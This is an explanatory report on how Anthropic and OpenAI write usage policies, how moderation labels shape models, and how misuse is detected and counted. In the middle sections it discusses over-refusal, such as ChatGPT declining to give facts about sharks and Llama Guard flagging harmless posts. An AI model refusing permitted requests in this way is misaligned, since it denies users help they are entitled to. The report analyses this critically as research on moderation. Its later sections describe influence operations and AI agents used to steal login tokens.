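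| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content about adults | Bans all explicit content, including erotic chat | Bans sexual violence and non-consensual intimate content |
| Political campaigns | Bans deception and voter suppression | Bans campaigning and lobbying |
| Police work | Bans making or suggesting decisions to investigate, arrest or prosecute | Requires approval, and human review of high-stakes actions |
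| Gambling for real money | Has no specific rule | Bans it |
| Cruelty towards the model | Bans it if "sustained and needless" | Has no specific rule |

Some of these bans are not absolute. Like OpenAI, Anthropic can agree on different restrictions with certain government customers if it considers the safeguards adequate.

The difference between Anthropic and OpenAI over campaigning is fairly new. In April 2024, Klyman counted both among the nine developers that explicitly prohibited political content. Anthropic has since narrowed its rules, and Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that campaigns no longer face a blanket ban on using Claude for personalised vote targeting. A candidate can now use Claude to write an honest leaflet. OpenAI bans even honest leaflets, which is simpler to enforce because nobody has to decide whether a leaflet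 is honest.

Anthropic also gives much more detail than OpenAI does on decisions about individuals. If an insurer uses a model to settle claims, Anthropic's policy allows the model to approve a claim in full without human review, where the law permits. If the model recommends refusing the claim or paying only part of it, a qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation must review it. The insurer must also tell the customer that it used AI. OpenAI prohibits automating high-stakes actions in insurance without human review, but the insurer has to work out whether paying a claim in full is such an action and how thorough the review should be.

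Anthropic's *Usage Policy update* from August 2025 limited these requirements to outputs that consumers see and excluded dealings between businesses. In the current version, their scope depends instead on whether the advice or decision concerns an individual, so they cover an employer that uses Claude to rank job applicants who never see the output. Anthropic has also removed journalism from its list of high-risk uses, according to Rijo.

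Social networks have no equivalent of the rule against cruelty to Claude, because it protects the product from the user. Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that the ban is for extreme cases with "no discernible purpose". Ordinary frustration, dark creative themes and research on models are exempt, so the novelist's murder scene would not count as cruelty.

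### Thirty developers' policies

Klyman's study is a useful check on whether Anthropic and OpenAI are typical. Klyman collected the policies of 30 developers, 19 of them American, as they stood in April 2024. Twelve let people download their main models. Klyman read each policy line by line and recorded every prohibited use, which produced 127 categories.

All 30 policies prohibited content that breaks the law. Misinformation or disinformation was explicitly banned in 26, as was harassment or abuse. Privacy violations, discrimination and harm to children each appeared in 21. Only seven policies explicitly mentioned weapons, and four mentioned content that encourages eating disorders. Anthropic had the longest list, with 69 prohibited uses. OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere each had 46, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had six.

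Explicit bans on misinformation were more common than explicit bans on child sexual abuse material, which leads Klyman to suggest that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to the severity of harm. The counts only weakly support this, because child sexual abuse material is illegal almost everywhere and so is already covered by the general ban on illegal content, whereas most misinformation is legal and has to be banned separately. Klyman also warns that a long list of prohibitions is not necessarily a strict policy. Developers of downloadable models averaged slightly more prohibitions than the others (24.5 versus 20), perhaps because it is easy to add a prohibition that the developer has no means of enforcing.

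Klyman found very little public information about enforcement. Of 14 developers that published transparency reports, ten gave some general details about enforcement, eight disclosed whether users could appeal, and seven disclosed whether they gave users a reason for a penalty. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. Klyman suggested that some companies may publish rules mainly for public relations, since they can do so without spending anything on enforcement.

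Disclosure has improved somewhat since then, at least at the two companies compared here. Anthropic now publishes figures on its bans, and OpenAI offers an appeal in its policy. Ban figures are evidence of some enforcement, but they don't measure what share of violations a company catches.

Klyman also worried about cloud companies that sell access to many developers' models. Amazon's cloud service offered models from seven developers, including Anthropic and Amazon itself, and Anthropic's policy agreed with each of the other six developers' policies on fewer than 60% of the categories. There was little evidence that such services enforced each developer's rules separately. OpenAI's new requirements address part of this problem by making intermediaries responsible for investigating violations.

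### Rules for users and rules for models

A usage policy sets rules for the people who use a model, while a model specification describes how the model itself should behave. Developers use the specification to guide training. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Klyman, who uses the term "model behavior policy", notes that these documents generally cover more than usage policies do. For instance, many developers train their models to be polite but don't punish users for asking for a rude poem.

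The two can therefore give different results for the same conversation. Anthropic tells users that a blocked answer doesn't by itself mean they have violated the usage policy. For example, a safeguard may block a biologist's innocent question because of its subject. Conversely, someone might ask for twenty short restaurant reviews, which the model could reasonably write as samples, and then post them under invented names. That user has broken the rule against fake reviews even though the model behaved properly.

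Violations of a usage policy and of a model specification also require different responses. The developer can warn or ban a user who breaks the usage policy, but if the model departs from its specification, the developer has to change the model or the software around it.

### Fixed rules or judgement

Fixed rules are useful because people can know them in advance. An insurer can design its claims process around Anthropic's requirements, and reviewers on different shifts can treat similar cases alike. Fixed rules also make decisions easier to appeal. A user can argue that a message did not threaten anyone, but it is much harder to dispute a finding that the message was generally undesirable.

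Nobody can write a rule for every case in advance, and a broad rule will prohibit things its writers never considered. Meta's policy for its Llama 2 model banned uses involving the operation of "heavy machinery" if they risked death or injury. Klyman points out that this could plausibly cover a robotics company that used the model to turn spoken instructions into commands for a robot. Bans on content about illegal drugs can also obstruct organisations that advise drug users on avoiding an overdose. A person who understood the purpose of either rule would probably make an exception.

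The argument for judgement is stronger for a model than for a human reviewer. A reviewer can leave a strange case for a colleague or ask for new guidance. A model usually has to respond immediately, even to requests that no policy writer imagined, so it needs some understanding of what the rules are for.

Judgement is also easier to abuse and hard for users to predict. Anthropic's ban on "needless" cruelty requires someone to decide whether a user had a purpose, and two reviewers might well disagree. Exceptions can also be unfair. Klyman observes that corporate customers may be able to negotiate looser terms, while individuals must accept the published ones. OpenAI's case-by-case approvals for partners fit that pattern.

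Anthropic's verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences are a partial answer. Users whose legitimate work triggers the automatic safeguards can apply for adjusted ones if they meet the relevant programme's conditions. Staff can examine an applicant's work before granting access, so they can learn more than a reviewer could from a single conversation. The novelist has no such programme to apply to.

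## How do moderation rules shape a model's answers?

Developers train chatbots partly on judgements about which answers are acceptable. Making those judgements is much like moderating content. In a talk at Harvard in March 2024, Dave Willner, OpenAI's former head of trust and safety, argued that moderation's mistakes therefore carry over into training. Iyer (2024) transcribed the talk in *Dave Willner on Moderating with AI*.

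### From sorting posts to training models

Willner divides moderation into choosing values and classifying content according to them. Public debate is mostly about values, because everyone has some, but Willner thinks moderation fails mainly at classification. He thought it was easy to decide whether mothers should be able to post breastfeeding photos on Facebook, but getting moderators to tell those photos consistently from other nudity was hard. A platform may also want to let members of a group reclaim a slur, but a moderator rarely knows who is writing or to whom.

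Willner thinks people are badly suited to this work. Someone who makes a thousand decisions a day can't use a hundred-page policy, so a workable policy has five or six pages. Moderators read it, form a rough idea of the rules, and rely on that until they get into trouble. They also start from different assumptions. When Facebook first outsourced nudity moderation to India, its rules banned a list of particular things and anything else "sexually explicit". The moderators began removing photos of people kissing and holding hands.

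Older classifiers have the same weaknesses because engineers train them to predict what a moderator would decide. If moderators apply a rule inconsistently, the classifier learns from inconsistent examples. Each policy change also requires thousands of new examples.

Willner then extends the argument to AI models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge sample answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds they preferred. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another model judges the answers. Both methods require sorting answers into better and worse. Developers also add classifiers to check users' requests and the model's replies. Willner concludes that progress on classification would help AI alignment as well as social media.

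Random errors in reviewers' labels partly cancel out over many examples. But a model trained on those labels will probably learn an error that most reviewers share, such as treating a kiss as sexually explicit.

### What agreement figures measure

Willner's numbers are recollections from his jobs, not published findings. He recalls that Facebook asked twelve employees to decide, without conferring, which items they would report as child sexual abuse material. They had spent a year making such reports to the American clearinghouse that collects them, but they agreed only about 40% of the time.

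Willner didn't explain how he calculated the 40%. If all twelve reviewers judged every item, it can't be the average agreement between two reviewers, because even when twelve people split six against six, 30 of the 66 possible pairs agree, which is 45%. He probably meant that all twelve gave the same answer on about 40% of the items. That is less alarming than it sounds, because if each reviewer was right 93% of the time and they erred independently, all twelve would agree on only about 42% of items.

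Within a week or two of trying GPT-4, Willner and a few engineers at OpenAI had it classifying content using a written policy and matching his decisions more than 90% of the time. How impressive that rate is depends on how many violations the sample contained.

Suppose two reviewers check the same 100 posts. Each flags 10, and 5 of the posts they flag are the same. They agree on those 5 and on the 85 that neither flagged, so their agreement is 90%. But two people who each flagged 10 posts at random would also agree on most of them. On average, both would flag 1 post and both would pass 81, which makes 82% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

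κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Here it is only 0.44, which is consistent with both reviewers flagging just 5 of the 15 posts that either of them flagged. If each had flagged half the posts, 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.8. A program that never flagged anything would match either reviewer 90% of the time but have a kappa of zero. It is impossible to tell how good GPT-4's result in Willner's test was without knowing the mix of posts. The result also measures agreement with one person, and Willner recalled a case in which a model's reasoning changed his mind.

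Agreement between human reviewers depends heavily on the cases. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of the researchers independently labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky and reached a kappa of 0.81. When two of the researchers chose the better decision on only those posts where two AI models had disagreed, their kappa was 0.27.

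Some of those disagreements seem to be about values. When one model called a post rude and the other called it safe, the two researchers agreed on the better decision only 40% of the time. Two people can understand a rule against rudeness equally well and still differ on how much rudeness a platform should tolerate. This makes Willner's division less clear than he suggests, though he expects people to argue more about values once classification improves.

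### Sharks and bears

Willner cites ChatGPT at its launch as an example of a chatbot misclassifying requests. OpenAI had trained it not to help plan violence or describe violence graphically, but it also refused to give facts about sharks. Researchers call it over-refusal when a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

The story supports a slightly different conclusion from Willner's, that the fault may have been a lack of harmless training examples about dangerous things, which more consistent labelling would not have fixed. OpenAI's labellers may have judged every example correctly. But if all the examples of violence were objectionable, the model could not have learned from them that a paragraph about a shark's teeth is fine.

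Classifiers built for chatbots can be similarly over-cautious. Majumdar and colleagues tested Llama Guard 4, Meta's model for detecting unsafe requests and answers, on 1,000 posts from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities. Human labellers considered all the posts harmless. Llama Guard flagged 15% of them under its own list of harms, and 4% when the researchers gave it Bluesky's policy instead. The general-purpose model that Meta had adapted to make Llama Guard flagged 2% under Bluesky's policy. Most of the excess flags therefore came from the list of harms, but the safety training seems to have contributed too.

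### Models that apply a written policy

Willner's remedy is to give a language model the written policy each time it makes a decision. Staff can then change a rule by editing the policy and test the new wording the same day. Researchers usually score such models by F1, a number between 0 and 1 that combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. For example, a classifier with 90% precision and 30% recall has an F1 of 0.45.

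Willner has a commercial interest in this idea, because his company, Zentropi, sells it as a model called CoPE. In *CoPE* (2025), Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues describe how they trained the model on contradictory examples. They wrote several policies on each subject, from permissive to very strict, so that the same post broke one policy and complied with another. To get both labels right, a model has to use the text of the policy rather than rely on what hate speech usually looks like.

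This method needs policies clear enough that different readers would reach the same decision. The team wrote a policy, had a language model reword it, and had another AI system label the same posts under both versions. People reviewed only the posts whose labels differed, then revised the policy and repeated the process until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 above 0.9. This saved a lot of human labelling, but reviewers would have missed any post that the AI system mislabelled the same way under both wordings.

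On the team's own hate speech test, CoPE scored 0.91 and OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o scored 0.87. Both scored 0.84 on an outside benchmark. CoPE did worst on harassment, at 0.73, and Chakrabarti and colleagues could not tell whether the data or the subject caused the low score. Harassment is hard to judge from text alone. Willner pointed out in his talk that calling someone an elephant might mean that they are fat, wise or Republican. The team tested CoPE only in English and avoided policies that depend on an author's intentions or on whether a claim is true.

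A second version of CoPE came out in May 2026. Zentropi's model card, *CoPE-B-A4B*, reports an average F1 of 0.81 across seven subjects, against 0.80 for the first version and 0.78 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Harassment remained difficult, with an F1 of 0.72. The differences between the models are small and were measured on Zentropi's own test set, and ROOST, an organisation that promotes open safety tools, reports that practitioners still lack reliable benchmarks for comparing such models. Zentropi advises against using CoPE without human review when the stakes are high.

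OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of policy-reading models, in October 2025. Its hardest test gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model was right about all of them. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations* (2025) reports that the larger model managed this 46.3% of the time, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5's reasoning version and 52.2% for an internal OpenAI tool. These figures understate accuracy on individual policies. A model that judged each of fifteen policies correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all fifteen right only 46% of the time. OpenAI didn't disclose how many policies it used, so the accuracy on each one is unknown.

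OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the models for subtle subjects, for risks with too few examples to train a classifier, and for cases where a good explanation matters more than speed. A written policy can therefore replace only some labelled data.

The Bluesky study provides a useful outside test of models given a platform's moderation policy. With Bluesky's policy, Google's Gemini 3.5 had an F1 score of 0.60 on a random sample of posts, compared with 0.22 for the platform's own moderation system. Gemini found 67% of the violations, but 45% of the posts it flagged were harmless. Bluesky's system found only 12% but flagged nothing harmless, so a platform that especially wants to avoid removing harmless posts might still prefer it. The models did considerably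 better with detailed rules than with short definitions alone, and flagged about half as many posts.

A model might score well without using the policy, by recognising harmful content on its own. *LPG* (2026) tests for this by deleting the rule that a post breaks and leaving the others in place, so the correct verdict becomes "safe". A small general-purpose model changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard, a model specialised for this kind of work, did so in only 36%. The experiment did not include CoPE, whose contradictory examples should help with this problem.

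Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, asked four models to judge texts separately for offensive wording, harmful intent and practical instructions. Someone who asks how to kill a person and get away with it shows harmful intent but gives no instructions. Meta's Llama 3.1 wrongly flagged the question for instructions as well as intent. It also flagged a user who asked which piracy websites to avoid.

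The researchers then tested the models on real chatbot conversations in which the correct answers on intent and instructions differed. The models got both right in only 6% to 17% of these conversations. The correct answers came from another model's scores, though on a sample of 200 texts they matched the majority of five human reviewers 82% to 98% of the time, depending on the criterion. The four models tested were also not the newest available. The result still matters for AI feedback, because if an AI judge confuses a dangerous subject with dangerous help, a chatbot trained on its judgments may learn to refuse to discuss the subject.

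### The people who label the data

Before models could do much of the work of judging content, OpenAI paid people in Kenya to do it. In November 2021, the month it published its first list of prohibited content, the company began sending tens of thousands of passages to Sama, an outsourcing firm. About three dozen workers labelled them for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, Perrigo reported in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023). OpenAI used the labels to build a detector for such content in ChatGPT and to help remove toxic text from training data, so the workers' decisions affected both what the model learned and which answers reached users.

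The workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50. Sama said workers could earn up to $3.74 and that the $12.50 covered all its costs. Employees said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift; Sama put the number at 70. At 250, a worker would have had just over two minutes for each passage, and some passages were longer than 1,000 words.

One worker asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label an explicit story as sexual violence if it began with a rape but later portrayed the victim as responding willingly. The documents Perrigo saw contain no reply. Someone still had to choose a label, and the training data wouldn't have shown that the choice was uncertain.

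All four employees Perrigo interviewed said the work had mentally scarred them. They described counselling as rare and unhelpful, while Sama said therapists were available at any time. Sama cancelled the work in February 2022, eight months early, saying that OpenAI had asked for images in some illegal categories for a separate project. OpenAI called this a miscommunication. Some workers lost their jobs, and most of the others lost a monthly bonus of about $70. One told Perrigo that the work had been "a way to provide for our families."

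In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) argue that red-teaming is repeating this history. Companies again began with their own employees, whose sense of what is harmful reflected their backgrounds, and then started moving work to outside contractors. Anthropic, for instance, recruited several hundred untrained crowdworkers to provoke an early chatbot into bad behaviour and rate the results. Gillespie and colleagues, who work at Microsoft Research, also give more weight to values than Willner does. They ask who decides which harms a red team should look for, since a team may never test for a harm its members don't recognise.

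Red-teaming may be distressing in ways that moderation isn't, because red-teamers have to think like harassers or traffickers and invent the abuse, while moderators see what other people have written. According to the essay, one risk is "moral injury", the distress of acting against one's own ethics. Its evidence comes mainly from research on moderators and similar workers, because there is little on red-teamers themselves.

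Willner thinks it is morally urgent to automate frontline moderation. He compares improving moderators' conditions to designing a better radiation suit when a robot could do the job. Gillespie and colleagues doubt that companies can fully automate moderators' judgements, and worry that partial automation would make the remaining workers easier to neglect. CoPE's training gives each side some support, since it reduced human labelling without eliminating it.

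### Cases nobody has labelled

Willner's argument would have a gap even if the labels were perfect. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on a thousand requests for help with violence, all correctly marked for refusal, and a thousand cooking questions, all correctly marked for an answer. The model might learn to refuse help with violence, or it might learn to refuse anything about blood, teeth or weapons. Both rules fit every label, so even perfect agreement between the labellers (a kappa of 1) would not show which one the model had learned. The developer could test this by asking a harmless question about sharks, which the model would refuse only if it had learned the second rule.

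Over-refusal is relatively easy to find because users notice it and complain. The developer can then add harmless questions about animals to the training data. A model that gives subtly bad help on an unfamiliar subject may attract no complaints. Red-teamers look for such cases, but they can only test the ones they think of.

Zentropi evaluated CoPE on posts and policies that it had kept out of training, which is good evidence that the model can apply an unfamiliar policy. But those policies covered the same seven subjects as the training data, so the tests do not show how well the model handles other subjects. Zentropi also notes that it has not yet optimised the second version for agents, which are models that carry out tasks rather than just answer questions.

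*AdaGuard* (2026) describes a model that judges agents by comparing a record of their actions with user-written rules. One version was right 89% of the time on one benchmark and 72% on another, so neither score reliably predicts its accuracy on a third. The model checks only for violations of the rules it receives, so if an agent causes harm in a way the user didn't foresee, the correct verdict is still that it broke no rules.

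## How is misuse found and stopped?

AI developers search for misuse mostly with automated systems. Reviewers look at some of what these systems flag, and investigators pursue organised groups that spread their activity over many accounts.

### One suspicious conversation

Suppose someone asks Claude for fifty versions of a text message saying that a parcel is stuck at customs and the recipient must pay a small fee to release it. While Claude answers, several classifiers check the conversation, each for a particular kind of harm. Anthropic builds these classifiers from Claude models, either by giving a model written instructions or by training it for the task.

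If a classifier flags the request as likely spam, Anthropic's software can steer the answer by adding instructions to the system prompt, a text that the model receives alongside the user's messages. Claude might then explain how parcel scams work instead of writing one. In a narrow set of cases, Anthropic stops Claude from responding.

Users may not notice when a developer has steered a chatbot's answer. Appel (2024) points out in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* that social networks mostly moderate posts after they appear, and that users can usually see when a post has been removed. Chatbot developers mostly moderate before the user sees an answer. A journalist who asked for sample scam messages for an article and got a vague answer might blame the model, and would have no decision to appeal.

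On its own apps, Anthropic also checks uploaded images against databases of known child sexual abuse material by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from each image. Platforms have long relied on this method. According to Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*, a limited stock of images, perhaps several hundred thousand, used to circulate repeatedly. But hash matching can't identify uncatalogued images, so Anthropic uses a classifier to look for new material.

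Anthropic also investigates patterns of violations across an account and can warn the user, suspend the account or, in severe cases, close it. People review some cases, though Anthropic doesn't specify which. Banned users can appeal.

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching and blocklists among the company's automatic methods for detecting misuse, and says staff "may review" what these flag. OpenAI considers how severe the violation is and whether the user has broken the rules before when choosing a penalty. It can use milder penalties than a ban, such as preventing a user from sharing a particular item. Users can appeal by email or through customer support.

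Both companies also accept reports from users. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes user reports as one of two pillars, alongside automatic detection. User reports are probably less useful for a chatbot than for a social network, because most chatbot conversations involve only one person, so the only person who could report misuse is often the one responsible for it.

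Users can also report the chatbot's answers. In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested OpenAI's reporting form by posing as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and discussing self-harm and eating disorders with ChatGPT. CCDH published the result as *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. OpenAI may have reviewed some of the unanswered reports, but the sender had no way to tell.

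### When almost everyone is innocent

Anthropic's classifiers must process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, without using too much computing power or penalising too many harmless users. Avoiding false positives is especially hard when violations are rare.

Imagine 100 million conversations, of which 1,000 are violations. A classifier has 99% recall, so it catches 990 of the violations. It also has a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning that it wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. That sounds low, but 1% of nearly 100 million is nearly a million. The prevalence is 1 in 100,000, or 0.00001, so the precision is:

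precision = (0.00001 × 0.99) / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.001

Only about one flag in a thousand marks a real violation. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each of the roughly one million flags would need more than 33,000 hours.

The company can then run a second check, with 99% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, on only the conversations that the classifier flagged. This check confirms 980 of the violations and wrongly confirms about 1,000 harmless conversations. Precision rises to about 50%, and the reviewer needs about 66 hours, but the company misses 20 violations instead of 10. Because the second check examines only about 1% of all conversations, the company can use a slower, more thorough model for it.

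This calculation assumes the two checks make their mistakes independently. Two language models reading the same words may well make the same mistakes, such as flagging the same crime novelist. If the second check wrongly confirmed 10% of the harmless conversations it received, about 100,000 of them would stay flagged and precision would be only 1%. A check that uses different evidence, such as how the account behaves, is more likely to be independent.

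The classifier's precision also depends on how common each kind of abuse is. If 1 conversation in 100 were spam, the same classifier would reach 50% precision without a second check. A single accuracy figure for a company's classifiers therefore means little without the prevalence of each harm.

It also makes sense for a company to steer an answer on a weak suspicion but require much stronger evidence before banning a user. If Anthropic steers an answer by mistake, a harmless user gets a more cautious reply than they wanted, but if it closes their account by mistake, they may lose a tool they need for work.

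### Abuse spread over many conversations

Even a perfect check of each conversation on its own would miss some abuse. Suppose a user asks for a comment opposing a wind farm, written in the voice of a retired bus driver. The next day they ask for one from a worried mother. By the end of the month they have 300 comments from 300 invented residents. A reviewer who saw only one of these requests would have good reason to allow it, since it might come from a playwright or a student.

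Anthropic looks for such patterns with hierarchical summarisation. Its software writes a short summary of each interaction, then analyses the summaries together for signs of a problem with the account. One summary might read "wrote a comment against a wind farm as a retired bus driver", which would be unremarkable on its own but not alongside 299 similar ones. Anthropic uses the technique to monitor possible cyber misuse and the computer use feature, which lets Claude operate a computer. Tests before the feature's launch suggested that it could help people produce and distribute spam, so Anthropic also prepared a way to switch it off for suspicious accounts.

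A summary may leave out the detail that reveals misuse. If the summaries of the wind farm comments omitted the invented identities, the comments would look like the work of an enthusiastic but honest campaigner. The user could also spread the comments over 300 accounts, which would defeat a method that examines one account at a time.

A separate Anthropic tool groups conversations into broad topics. Staff can use it to see how common a kind of request is without reading individual users' conversations.

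### What the figures count

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), far more than in earlier periods. It banned 1.1 million in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), and 1.45 million in the second half of 2025.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans as a share of appeals |
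|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic doesn't explain the jump. Abuse may have grown or detection improved, but the total may also include more kinds of violations than before. In 2025, Anthropic mentioned only violations of its usage policy beside the figures. It now also mentions its terms of service and its policy on supported regions, so some users may have been banned only for using Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

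The number of banned accounts is also a poor guide to the number of offenders. Anthropic has accused the Chinese company Alibaba of using more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training its own models, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). If Anthropic banned all of them, this one campaign would add more than 3,500 bans to the total.

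Even a count of real offenders banned wouldn't measure success, because it omits the ones who got away. A company might ban 900 of its 1,000 scammers one year and 2,000 of 10,000 the next. Its bans would more than double while the share of scammers it caught fell from 90% to 20%. On the other hand, a company that made scams unprofitable might ban fewer people each year because fewer tried.

To estimate recall, a company has to estimate prevalence by checking a random sample of conversations, including ones nobody flagged. Rare harms require very large samples. At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, a random sample of a million conversations would contain only about ten violations. Anthropic studies the prevalence of particular harms internally but doesn't publish it alongside its ban numbers.

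Successful appeals are similarly hard to interpret. The 42,000 overturned bans were about 0.4% of all bans in the first half of 2026, which would be close to the error rate if every wrongly banned user had appealed and won. If the users who appealed were typical of everyone Anthropic banned, the error rate would be about 11%, or more than a million accounts. The true figure is probably between these, since innocent users have more reason to appeal than people running thousands of fake accounts, but many innocent users won't appeal.

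OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives no overall number of bans or appeals, but gives the number of reports sent to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for child abuse reports. OpenAI sent 126,597 in the first half of 2026. Anthropic sent 15,079, of which 12,614 came from hash matching and 2,018 from its classifier for new images. Another 193 concerned other dangers to children, such as grooming and trafficking.

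The companies differ in size and in what their products do, so the eightfold difference in reports doesn't mean that OpenAI has eight times as much of this abuse or is eight times as good at finding it. OpenAI also says that it may send several reports about the same user or image, and that its total includes supplementary reports.

European law requires more detailed figures, but these can also mislead. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company may take several actions over one item and counts each separately. It also records warnings under a heading for suspensions. The total is therefore a poor measure of how many users were suspended.

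### From accounts to operators

Banning one account does little to stop a group that can register another the same day. Threat intelligence teams therefore try to find all of a group's accounts and learn who runs them. Anthropic's team looks for unusual spikes in account activity, compares the company's data with outside reports, and watches hacker forums and messaging platforms.

OpenAI's investigators use a method that people such as Ben Nimmo developed while studying covert influence campaigns on social networks. Nimmo co-founded the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, a think tank, before working at Graphika and Meta (OpenAI, *Event Replay*, 2025). The investigators link accounts that seem to work together, try to identify who runs them, and judge how many real people a campaign reached. They ban the accounts, share information with other companies and the authorities,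 and publish some of the cases.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes a cluster of users who wrote to ChatGPT in Russian and asked for social media comments, mostly in English. They told it to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian. They also used VPNs to disguise their location, because OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia. Investigators found the comments on five platforms, many of them promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with an address in Israel.

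OpenAI then looked beyond ChatGPT and checked 36 articles on the institute's website. It found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some of it under the wrong author's name. An article about Germany referred to "the Svetofor coalition". "Svetofor" is Russian for traffic light, and Germans called the government in question the traffic-light coalition, after its parties' colours, so the text had probably gone through machine translation from a Slavic language. The institute also published a "sovereignty index" that was flattering to Russia.

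OpenAI concluded that the accounts very likely originated in Russia. It was less sure about the institute, because several real people in Israel also appeared to have represented it, and OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the users in Russia.

Journalists checked part of this. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, reached Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor the institute listed as an expert, who denied any association with it. Some other listed experts had died before the institute existed. The institute insisted it was a legitimate think tank and argued that it wasn't responsible for third parties who cited its work. This is a reasonable answer to the evidence from ChatGPT, but it doesn't explain the copied articles.

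OpenAI judges a campaign's reach using the Breakout Scale, which has six categories. Category 2 means activity on several platforms with little evidence that real people picked it up, while Category 3 requires some sign that they did. Most of the August campaign's posts got few views, but its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, and OpenAI placed the campaign at the lower end of Category 3.

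Follower counts can be misleading. OpenAI found an X account with 17,000 followers that had posted for three days in 2014 under a different name and did not post again until mid-2024. This pattern is typical of a stolen account, whose followers signed up for different content.

### Dark Clark

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) covers two campaigns that used invented journalists and a supposed research centre. OpenAI rated the Russian campaign Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level.

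OpenAI named this campaign Dark Clark after Mia Clark, the fictional head of the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a Latin American think tank. OpenAI linked the centre to the Russian users because they had used ChatGPT to write reports about wages, hiring and firing, which suggested that they ran the organisation (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*). Its employees in Latin America apparently did not know this. They did research in good faith and produced much of what the centre published (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

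The operators mainly used ChatGPT for office paperwork. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that they wrote updates for an unknown superior, and that in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with its models. OpenAI could therefore see what the operators told their boss, whereas a social network can usually see only what a campaign posts.

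OpenAI found that the operators had told their boss they were behind events they had nothing to do with, so it looked for evidence elsewhere. In Bolivia, the government had to deny a story based on a fake recording in which a water company employee said the state was about to cut off La Paz's water supply. In Peru, the operators claimed to have sent schools a fake official email telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. Newspapers in Peru and Poland carried matching stories, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

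An official denial is good evidence that a story spread widely but much weaker evidence that people believed it, so a Category 5 rating shouldn't be read as a measure of how many people the campaign persuaded.

In 2024, when most campaigns OpenAI found were failing, Nimmo argued that AI helps propagandists produce material but doesn't solve their main problem, which is getting it in front of people in a credible way (Michigan Public, 2024). The Iranian campaign in the October report tests this idea because the same operators tried two methods. They pitched articles to editors under seven invented names and got almost 100 published, which OpenAI rated Category 4. They also generated batches of social media comments, which drew little response and rated Category 2. AI helped with both, but only the articles reached readers through editors and established websites.

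### Criminals with stolen keys

Criminals pose a different problem for investigators, because an account's owner may be one of the victims. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes several groups of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it unless they pay.

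One French-speaking operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and access keys that programmers had left inside. Another affiliate broke into a software provider and used that access to steal data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In one part of that theft, the attackers collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

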